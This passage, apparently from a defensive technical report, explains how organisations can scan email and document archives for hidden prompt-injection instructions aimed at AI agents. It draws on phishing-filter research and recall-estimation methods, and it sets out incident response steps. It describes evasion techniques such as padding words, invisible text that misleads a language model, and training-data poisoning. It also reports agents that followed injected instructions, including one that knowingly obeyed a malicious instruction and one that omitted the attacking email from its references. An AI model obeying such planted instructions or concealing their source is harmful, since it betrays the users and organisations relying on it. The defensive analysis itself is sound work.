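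They also used customer complaints as an outside test, picking five organisations at random from those that had reported missed attacks. In the month of the reports, the detector had caught 60 attacks at these organisations and missed 5. In one missed attack, the sender used a job title instead of a name, and in two others the sender impersonated someone outside the company. These counts give a recall of 92%, but they leave out attacks that nobody noticed. But the sample also excludes organisations with no reported misses, where the detector may have done better.

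### Phishing from hijacked accounts

Checking the sender's address doesn't help when an attacker has taken over a colleague's real account. Ho, Cidon and colleagues collected 113 million emails sent by employees of 92 organisations for *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019). They trained a detector on three months of this mail and tested it on the 87 million emails from the next four months.

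The detector relied mostly on how obscure the linked website was (a weight of 0.42, where all the weights add up to 1) and how many people received the email (0.34). Whether the same people had received an email together before had a weight of 0.17, and a list of about 150 phrases common in phishing had a weight of only 0.06.

In the test, the detector raised 316 false alarms, or 3.6 per million emails, and its precision was 23%. It found 96 of 110 known attacks, counting all emails with the same sender and subject as one attack. Nobody had reported 49 of the 96.

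The recall of 87% includes attacks known only because the detector found them. Of the 61 attacks that people reported, it caught 47, or 77%. Some of the 14 it missed may have used attachments, which it was not designed to check. But its recall across all attacks could also be lower than 77%, since people are more likely to report a clumsy message sent to hundreds of colleagues than a careful one sent to two.

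The precision may be higher than a typical company would get. Ho, Cidon and colleagues chose 23 of the 92 organisations because those organisations had already reported this kind of attack, which raises the prevalence of attacks in the sample.

An attacker could avoid the detector by writing to only a few people. Ho, Cidon and colleagues point out that this might not be worthwhile, because on average an attacker had to reach 542 employees to compromise one more account. The need to reach so many people protects companies from phishing, but it does little to protect an archive from hidden instructions, because a single stored email can reach an agent every time somebody asks a question that retrieves it.

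### Google's filter for phishing pages

Large providers have a steady supply of fresh examples, which a single company lacks. In *Large-Scale Automatic Classification of Phishing Pages*, Whittaker, Ryner and Nazif (2010) describe how Google used them to maintain its public list of phishing websites. Each day, the system received about five million web addresses from spam in Gmail and about a thousand from users' reports. It retrained its classifier daily on roughly ten million pages from the previous three months, taking the labels from the existing list. The list had gaps and errors, but the classifier still learned to recognise new phishing pages.

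On 1.5 million pages collected after its training data, the classifier caught 92% of the phishing pages and raised 166 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 0.011%. Its precision was 99%, but that depended on the share of phishing pages, which was 1.1% because most of the addresses came from spam. With the same error rates and 8 attacks per million pages, precision would be about 6%.

A single campaign against one bank's customers supplied about 51,000 of the 104,000 phishing pages in the training data. Training on some of these copies and testing on others would have made the classifier look better than it was, so Whittaker and colleagues divided the data by the date each page first appeared, which kept most campaigns in one part. Tests of prompt-injection detectors need a similar precaution, because a few dozen templates account for most of the injected instructions found on the web.

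Training on the system's own list can also compound its mistakes, because a harmless page listed by mistake becomes a training example and may lead the next classifier to add similar pages. People at Google checked users' reports and complaints by hand to catch such errors, although this covered less than 1% of the pages. A team that trains a detector on text that its own scans flagged would need a similar check.

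The four systems worked at very different levels of prevalence:

| System | Known attacks per million items | False alarms per million items | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password theft, Berkeley laboratory (Ho, Sharma and colleagues) | 0.05 | 40 | 0.2% |
| Forged requests from colleagues (Cidon and colleagues) | 21 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 98% |
| Hijacked accounts (Ho, Cidon and colleagues) | 1.3 | 3.6 | 23% |
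| Phishing pages (Whittaker and colleagues) | 11,000 | 110 | 99% |

The figures for the Berkeley laboratory and hijacked accounts count each campaign once, however many emails it included. All four false-alarm rates are low enough to make scanning a large archive practical. The middle two would give a precision above 60% at 8 attacks per million if recall also stayed the same. All four systems used other information besides the message text.

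### Padding and invisible text

Early statistical spam filters scored each message by adding up weights for its words. Words common in spam raised the score, words common in legitimate mail lowered it, and the filters blocked messages with high scores. Spammers responded by padding their messages with words that lowered the score.

Lowd and Meek measured how well adding words to spam gets it past filters in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). They trained two kinds of filter on about 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Adding random dictionary words made spam easier to detect, because much spam already contained them. Words common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better. Adding about 110 of them got half of the blocked spam past one filter, and adding about 150 got half past the other. A spammer who could send test messages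 and see the results needed only 29 words for one filter and 9 for the other, but finding those words took more than 60,000 test messages.

Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters became easier to fool. This is a bad sign for archive scans, which need a much lower false-positive rate. Newer classifiers have a similar weakness. ProtectAI's score for an instruction falls when harmless text surrounds it.

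Lowd and Meek found only one effective remedy, which was frequent retraining. After they padded the spam in 5,000 more messages and retrained both filters on them, the filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. However, the simulated spammers did not look for new words after the retraining.

Attackers can also exploit retraining by sending messages meant to corrupt the training data. Nelson and colleagues (2008) found that an attacker who controls 1% of the training messages can make a spam filter unusable. The attacker fills spam with ordinary words, so the filter learns to treat legitimate mail as spam. Partly for this reason, Barracuda's staff review examples from customers before using them for training.

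Spammers can also hide the padding from the recipient. *Too salty to handle* (2025) describes 17 months of monitoring by Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group. Some senders put invisible characters between the letters of a brand name. Hidden French words led Microsoft's filter to misidentify the language of one English phishing email. Hidden text can mislead language models too. GPT-4o mini rated the intent of one phishing email as neutral, but a short piece of invisible text changed the rating to positive. Another piece changed the model's reading of the email's purpose from requesting an action to scheduling a meeting.

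Spam filters often discard invisible text. Cisco Talos recommends removing it before the other checks, and Barracuda's detector ignores text with a font size of zero. A scan for hidden instructions has to include this text, so it can't run on the cleaned text that a spam filter produces.

Old spam will also cause false alarms. Junk folders can hold large amounts of hidden text written to confuse filters, which contains no instructions for a model. Legitimate mail also hides content, for example when a message includes separate layouts for phones and computers.

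### Removing mail after delivery

Filters often reclassify messages after delivering them. Microsoft explains that attackers may send a link to an inactive page and add malicious content to the page once the message is in the inbox. Microsoft's zero-hour auto purge then removes the message. It also covers Teams chat messages, and in May 2026 Microsoft announced that the feature would also search the Deleted Items folder.

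Microsoft's published figures do not show what share of delivered attacks the purge catches. In a March 2026 benchmark, Microsoft reports that the purge removed 70.8% of malicious messages that had reached the inbox, and that add-on filters from other companies removed 29.2%. These figures add up to 100%, so they must be shares of the messages removed. The split could be the same even if the purge and the add-on filters together had removed only 1,000 of 10,000 malicious messages that reached inboxes.

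Microsoft (2026) later reported that its share of the malicious mail caught after delivery had risen from 45% to an average of 96%. This figure has the same limitation, because it would also rise if the other companies caught fewer attacks.

These systems routinely remove mail that has already been delivered. Barracuda's detector also has access to stored mail, and Cidon and colleagues mention that they can go back and find attacks it missed. Purged messages can be hard to trace, however. According to Microsoft's *Zero-hour auto purge*, the mailbox audit log does not record the removal as a system action, so an investigator has to look in a separate tool called Threat Explorer.

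### Which signals an archive scan can use

Email filters depend on five kinds of information that are only partly available for hidden instructions:

| Signal | Available for hidden instructions in an archive? | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Sender history | Yes for email, less often for documents and saved web pages | Document owners and website records |
| Volume | Only when attackers reuse their text | Lists of known instructions shared between organisations |
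| User reports | Hardly at all | Agent logs and tests with an isolated agent |
| Links | For some attacks | Other destinations, such as bank accounts |
| Rapid labels | No | Confirmed finds, planted examples and ranking without labels |

Sender history is the most promising signal. A filter must classify a new sender's email when it arrives, but a scan of an archive can check whether that sender ever wrote again. Ho, Sharma and colleagues calculated that about 1.1 million of the laboratory's emails came from new names that never became regular correspondents. This is only 0.3% of the mail, but still far too many emails to read.

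The check could be much more useful for sorting alarms raised by other detectors. The two-stage scan described earlier left 627 hidden instructions and 54,400 false alarms. Suppose these items were emails, and one-time senders accounted for four fifths of the hidden instructions but only 0.3% of the false alarms. A list limited to these senders would contain about 500 hidden instructions and 160 false alarms, a precision of 75%.

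That estimate is probably too optimistic. The laboratory's one-time senders included conference organisers, software advertisers and support desks, whose messages may trigger a detector more often than ordinary mail. If 5% of the false alarms came from one-time senders, precision would be about 16%. The list would also miss the other fifth of the hidden instructions, so it should be used only to decide what to read first.

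The reputation of the network that sent a message is less helpful. Luo, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails*, studied more than 800,000 phishing emails that had reached companies' mailboxes. Over a third came from networks that send almost entirely legitimate mail, including those of Amazon and Microsoft. Another 40% came from networks with an unusually high share of phishing, but most of these networks had a high share in only one of the three months studied. A scan could look up a network's share of phishing for the month a message arrived, if someone kept the records, but this would still reveal little about mail sent through Amazon.

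Scans can also check claims of authority, much as Barracuda's detector checks names. An email presented as company policy but sent from outside the company deserves a closer look, although many attacks may not involve such a claim.

A scan of stored mail can help detect mass mailings by counting copies across every mailbox and over many years, while a filter on delivery can count only what has arrived so far. But a careful attacker may send a single email, and a company may hold only one copy of a message that went to thousands of others. Google had an advantage because it could see the same web address in many users' mail. Companies could get part of this advantage by sharing the wording of confirmed instructions, as long as they remove private details first.

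User reports are the biggest advantage that phishing filters have over scanners for hidden instructions. Of the 1,902 phishing emails in Ho, Cidon and colleagues' collection, users had reported 1,694. People can report a phishing email because they see it, but they usually don't see a hidden instruction, and they may not recognise its effect when an assistant leaves something out of a summary.

Agent logs could replace some of these reports. If an agent tries to contact an unfamiliar website while preparing a summary, the items it has just read are worth checking. The logs could also narrow the search, as clicks did at the Berkeley laboratory, where they reduced it to 0.5% of the mail. An organisation has no such logs before it connects an agent, but it could run several thousand typical questions through the agent's retrieval software. It could then start by reading the emails from outsiders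 that appear in answer to many unrelated questions, as the EchoLeak email was designed to do.

Another option is to give suspicious items to an isolated agent with invented data, ask it to do a simple task, and see whether it does something else. This can confirm an attack, but an item that passes may still be unsafe, because models followed the instructions found on the web in only 1.6% of trials.

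Links were the strongest signal for phishing from hijacked accounts, and they are easier to judge later, once more malicious sites have been identified. When Barracuda's staff opened a sample of old phishing links, most led to a browser warning because the sites had since been identified as dangerous. A scan can compare every link in an archive with current lists of malicious sites. It can also look for other destinations, such as bank accounts, phone numbers and email addresses, since an instruction to redirect a payment needs one of these. However, these checks can miss an instruction to delete files or give a favourable summary, because it needs no destination.

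Fast labelling would help an archive scan mainly by supplying more training examples, since the scan can wait months for better data. Barracuda started with more than 7,000 labelled attacks, and Google had about 100,000 phishing pages in a single training set. Chen and colleagues' collection of attacked web pages is large enough to train a detector, but no comparable public collection seems to exist for corporate mail. A team can add its own confirmed finds and write further examples, although a detector trained on them may learn only the tricks the team already knows.

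The ranking method from the Berkeley laboratory needs no labelled attacks. A team could rank items by how unfamiliar the sender is, how much of the text is concealed, how strongly a detector reacts and how often the agent's software retrieves the item. The team would have to choose measures on which attacks are extreme, because one ordinary value can move an attack far down the ranking. A malicious instruction written in plain view by a regular supplier would look ordinary on the first two measures. Ho, Sharma and colleagues suggest a looser rule that compares items on most of the measures instead of all, but they did not test it.

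## Estimating what was missed and when to scan again

A scan's misses are hard to count because they are among millions of documents that nobody has read. Suppose a team picks 10,000 unflagged documents at random, reads them all and finds no hidden instructions. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 300 per million, or 30,000 in an archive of 100 million documents. That is far more than the 800 or so the team expected in the whole archive, so the sample barely improves its estimate.

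### How lawyers check discarded documents

Lawyers have the same problem when they search millions of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit. The null set is the documents that the search leaves out, and elusion is the share of those that are relevant. In a dispute over the price of a drug, the plaintiffs wanted the manufacturer to check a random sample of its null set, and the manufacturer objected to the cost. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in its *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018), found the check reasonable and proportionate. The plaintiffs had proposed a 95% confidence level and a margin of error of 2 percentage points, which requires a sample of about 2,400 documents.

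A sample of that size is far too small to estimate how many hidden instructions were missed. If none of the 2,400 sampled documents contained one, up to 125,000 could still remain in the example archive. A low elusion rate also doesn't show that a scan works when hidden instructions are rare, because a scan that flagged nothing would leave only 8 per million documents.

*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that vendors and commentators have grossly exaggerated how accurately samples can measure recall. Estimating elusion to within 2 points does not give recall to within 2 points. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021), estimating recall to within 5 points takes a random sample containing about 385 relevant documents. That means reading 38,500 documents if 1% are relevant, and 48 million, or nearly half the archive, if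 8 per million are.

Checking only the null set also overlooks reviewers' mistakes. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a study by the law firm Redgrave, in which 24 reviewers and a learning program searched 45,004 documents from an opioid case. A sample of the discarded documents contained nothing relevant, which implied a recall of 100%. An expert then read a random sample of the whole collection, which put recall at 64%. Reviewers had read relevant documents and marked them irrelevant, so those documents were not in the pile that the first check sampled.

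O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, found a similar gap in a lawsuit over a failed Irish insurer. Sampling the discards overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points on five of six topics and understated it by 14 on the sixth. Two of these researchers had created a rival to the software being checked, but the Redgrave result is similar. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* reports that courts in two recent cases rejected checks limited to the discards and also required samples of the documents that reviewers had accepted and rejected.

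### Sampling where misses are more likely

A team can learn more from the same amount of reading by taking more of its sample from documents that came close to being confirmed. It then multiplies the finds in each group to allow for the documents it didn't read:

estimated misses = sum over all groups of (documents in the group ÷ documents read) × hidden instructions found

The two-stage scan described earlier supplies natural groups. Its small classifier passed about 1.35 million documents to a language model, which passed 55,000 to human reviewers. If the reviewers missed 30% of the real instructions they saw, they confirmed 439 of the original 800. In this invented check, the team reads 10,000 of the other documents:

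| Group | Documents | Actual misses | Read | Found | Each find stands for | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by reviewers | 54,588 | 188 | 2,000 | 7 | 27 | 191 |
| Rejected by the language model | 1.3 million | 157 | 7,000 | 1 | 185 | 185 |
| Rejected by the classifier | 98.6 million | 16 | 1,000 | 0 | 98,600 | 0 |

The estimate of 376 misses is close to the actual 361 and implies a recall of 54% for the whole scan. A uniform sample of 10,000 documents would have had less than a 4% chance of including at least one miss.

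The good match is partly luck. With only one find in the second group, the 95% confidence interval for that group runs from about 5 to 1,000 misses. The third group's estimate is even less certain, because finding nothing in 1,000 documents is consistent with almost 300,000 misses. If the team had found one of the 16 instructions there, the estimate would have risen by 98,600. The team should therefore report the groups separately.

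The method works well for the reviewers' mistakes, which are concentrated in a small set of documents. It works badly for attacks that a detector scores as completely harmless, such as the politely worded instruction that three detectors scored near zero. The team can partly compensate by grouping the unflagged documents by something the detector didn't use, such as concealed text or a sender who wrote only once.

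The second reading has errors too. In the Redgrave study, the expert changed his mind about ten documents after seeing an AI system's reasons for calling them relevant. Cameron points out that if those changes were right, the expert had missed about 12% of the relevant documents in his own sample. Whoever rereads dismissed alarms should not know the earlier decision, and the team should treat the resulting count of misses as slightly low.

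Yang and colleagues estimate the number of misses without extra reading by adding up the probabilities that a trained model assigns to the unread documents. If 1,000 documents each have a 2% chance of being relevant, the estimate is 20 misses. This worked well in their tests on legal-style reviews, but in the example archive the probabilities would have to be extremely accurate. An average error of 0.001 percentage points across 100 million documents would change the estimate by 1,000 misses.

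### Planting known attacks

Another approach is to plant attacks in the archive before the scan and count how many the scan finds. If the team plants n attacks and the scan finds k of them, the estimated recall is k ÷ n. The 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) ÷ n)

If the scan finds 160 of 200 planted attacks, recall is 80%, give or take 5.5 points. This margin of error depends on the number of planted attacks, not the size of the archive. The team should leave the planted attacks out when it calculates precision, because they inflate the share of attacks in the archive.

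Recall measured on planted attacks applies only to similar attacks. Suppose the team plants 100 blunt orders to ignore previous instructions and 100 instructions worded as office business, and the scan finds 98 of the blunt orders and 30 of the others. If 90% of the real attacks are blunt, overall recall is 91%. If half are blunt, it is 64%. Nobody knows the real mix, so the team should publish a separate recall figure for each kind.

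Airports have long used planted targets to test security officers. Software adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the images of passengers' bags and records whether the officer notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 officers at a European airport. They compared the scores with results from covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who noticed more planted images were also more likely to find the real items. But officers found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the planted images. Planted tests can therefore show which of two detectors is better while overstating the share of real targets each will find.

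Planted images can also look artificial, for example when a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 officers examined a sample of planted images. Nearly one in six of the images had this flaw, which made them easier to spot. But the effect on the overall score was small, since without the flaw the airport's miss rate would have been an estimated 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Choosing planted attacks that are too easy is probably a bigger danger than small signs of artificiality.

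A planted email shouldn't be identifiable by a test account's address or missing headers. The team can insert attacks into copies of real messages, attachments and saved pages, so that the test covers text extraction as well as detection. It should use different attacks each time and keep them out of the detector's training data. At the airport, officers' scores on planted images rose over four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the officers had improved or had learned to recognise the images.

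An attack planted to measure recall may also work on a real agent. The team should either run the test on a copy of the archive that no agent can reach, or plant only instructions that ask for something harmless and remove them all afterwards. It should also keep planted attacks rare among the alarms that people review. Reviewers miss fewer attacks when attacks are common, so planting too many would make the measured recall too high.

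### Comparing two detectors

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how many items both missed. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose detector A leads to 400 confirmed finds and detector B to 300, and 200 of these are the same. B found half of A's finds. If B also found half of all the hidden instructions, its 300 finds imply a total of 600:

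total = A's finds × B's finds ÷ shared finds = 400 × 300 ÷ 200 = 600

Together the detectors found 500 different instructions, so about 100 are still undetected. The Chapman estimator, a slightly corrected version of this calculation, adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 from the result. It gives a total of 599.5, with a 95% interval of roughly 566 to 633.

*Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) applies the same idea to two authors searching separately for papers to include in a literature survey. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies it to text classifiers, which is closer to an archive scan. In a sample of 2,000 prediction markets, a keyword search flagged 49 as belonging to the category of interest and a search by meaning flagged 56, with 30 in common. The Chapman estimate of the total was 91, with an interval of 78 to 104. The paper does not treat this estimate as reliable,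 because the two searches may have missed the same markets.

The method's main weakness is that both detectors can miss the same instructions. If the archive in the example contained another 300 instructions that neither detector could recognise, the real total would be 900, but the overlap would be unchanged and the formula would still give 600. The team would believe it had found 83% of the instructions when it had found 56%. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that related lists often cause such underestimates in public health and demography. In a simulation from *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021), wrongly treating two of three lists as independent gave an estimate that 95.4% of the population had been caught, when the true share was 87.5%.

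The formula can also give too high a total, for example when the detectors share few finds because one specialises in English text and the other in other languages. The best pair would use unrelated evidence without specialising in different attacks. A text classifier and a search of agent logs for strange behaviour might come close, if the organisation has such logs.

The counts should include only finds that reviewers have confirmed. If 100 of A's 400 finds were false alarms that B didn't raise, the correct estimate would be 450 (300 × 300 ÷ 200) instead of 600. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) describes a simulated disease register in which one list contained wrong diagnoses. The Chapman estimate averaged about 697 cases when there were really 500.

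Copies cause the opposite problem. They make the detectors seem to agree more often than they do, which makes the estimate of misses too low. If 100 of the 200 shared finds were copies of one message, counting them as a single find would raise the estimated number of misses from 100 to 198. The team should therefore count distinct texts.

The estimate can also help a team decide when to stop looking. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) describes a rule that ends a document review when a related estimator indicates that recall has reached a target. A more cautious version of the rule waits until the 95% confidence interval supports that conclusion. A team scanning an archive could keep adding detectors until the estimated number of misses is low enough, although attacks that every detector misses would remain invisible.

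### What to do with a confirmed find

The first step is to withhold the item from every agent, which is quick and easy to reverse. Deleting the original email may not be enough, because retrieval software often keeps a copy of the text in a search index. The team also has to remove the item from the index, then run a test question that used to retrieve it and check that it no longer appears.

Before anyone deletes the original file, the team should keep an exact copy as evidence, including headers, attachments and concealed text. A screenshot isn't enough because it leaves out the concealed text. The team should also record where the file was stored, when it arrived, who could open it and which detector flagged it. The evidence should be kept where no agent can read it. If an analyst pastes the instruction into a support ticket, an agent that summarises tickets may obey it.

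The next step is to search the whole archive for copies and close variants, including in documents the scan passed as clean. The search should cover replies that quote the message, forwarded copies and translations. It should also cover text agents wrote, since an agent may have copied the instruction into a summary, a meeting note or its own long-term memory.

Finally, the team has to find out whether any agent read the item, which logs of retrieved items can show, and what the agent did next. An investigator checks everything the agent did after reading the item, including messages sent, web addresses requested, files changed and memories saved. The agent's visible answer is weak evidence. Copilot left the EchoLeak email out of its references. Khodayari and colleagues saw six cases in which a model recognised an injected instruction as malicious and followed it anyway, so a warning about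 suspicious text doesn't prove that the agent ignored it.

If the logs show that no agent opened the item, the team can close the case once it has dealt with the copies. If the logs are missing or don't go back far enough, the team should assume that any agent with access may have read it. It can then check for the outcomes the instruction was meant to produce, such as a changed bank account or a new rule that forwards mail. If an agent did act on the instruction, the team has to undo whatever it can, remove any saved memories, and replace any passwords or access keys the agent may have exposed.

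### When to scan again

A new attack pattern is a good reason to scan the archive again, and the scan can look only for that pattern. If attackers start using an unfamiliar encoding, a simple program can search for it. If the new pattern is a style of writing, the team will probably need a new detector and should test it by planting examples in that style.

A new detector is worth a full rescan if it finds planted attacks that the old one missed without raising too many more false alarms. Reviewing alarms takes far more work than rerunning a small classifier, so the team should store each decision with a fingerprint of the document, a short code that changes whenever the content does. Reviewers then don't have to reread unchanged documents they have already judged harmless. The attacks confirmed from each detector's alarms also provide the two lists needed for capture–recapture, which estimates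 how many attacks both detectors missed.

If an update lets an agent read scanned images or listen to recorded calls, the team has to check those files for hidden instructions, even if they have been in the archive for years, because earlier scans couldn't extract their text. The same applies to a password-protected attachment once someone supplies the password. The rest of the archive doesn't need another scan.

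Connecting a new agent changes the harm that stored documents could do, but it may not require running the detector again. In the earlier cost example, alarms from mail read by an agent that could make payments were worth reviewing at a far lower precision than alarms from the general store, which agents rarely opened. If the organisation gives the payment agent access to the general store, many alarms there that weren't worth reviewing become worth reviewing. A team that stored the detector's scores can apply a lower threshold and review the additional items before it connects the agent.

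These triggers depend on somebody noticing a change. Repeating the scan once a year on material from outsiders would be a sensible fallback.

### What a scan cannot cover

A scan can examine the web pages that stored documents link to, but only as they are on the day of the scan. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the pages on which they had found instructions in October 2025. Of the 8,620 pages with a copy from a year earlier, 5,672 already contained an instruction. The other third appeared clean in the same phrase search and gained an instruction within the year. That share would be far lower for ordinary web pages, because the sample included only pages that ended up with an instruction. Still, a harmless link in an old email can become dangerous without any change to the email, so an agent that follows the link has to treat the page as new text.

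Shared documents can also change after a scan. The team can compare document fingerprints every night and rescan any that have changed, but an agent might read a document minutes after someone edits it.

Items that arrive after a scan are a larger gap. If an organisation receives 50,000 items a day and 10 per million contain a hidden instruction, one arrives every two days on average. With a yearly scan, each would be available to agents for an average of about six months before the scan could find it. A nightly scan of new items would cut the wait to hours, but an agent that answers email as it arrives would still read the instruction before the scan ran.
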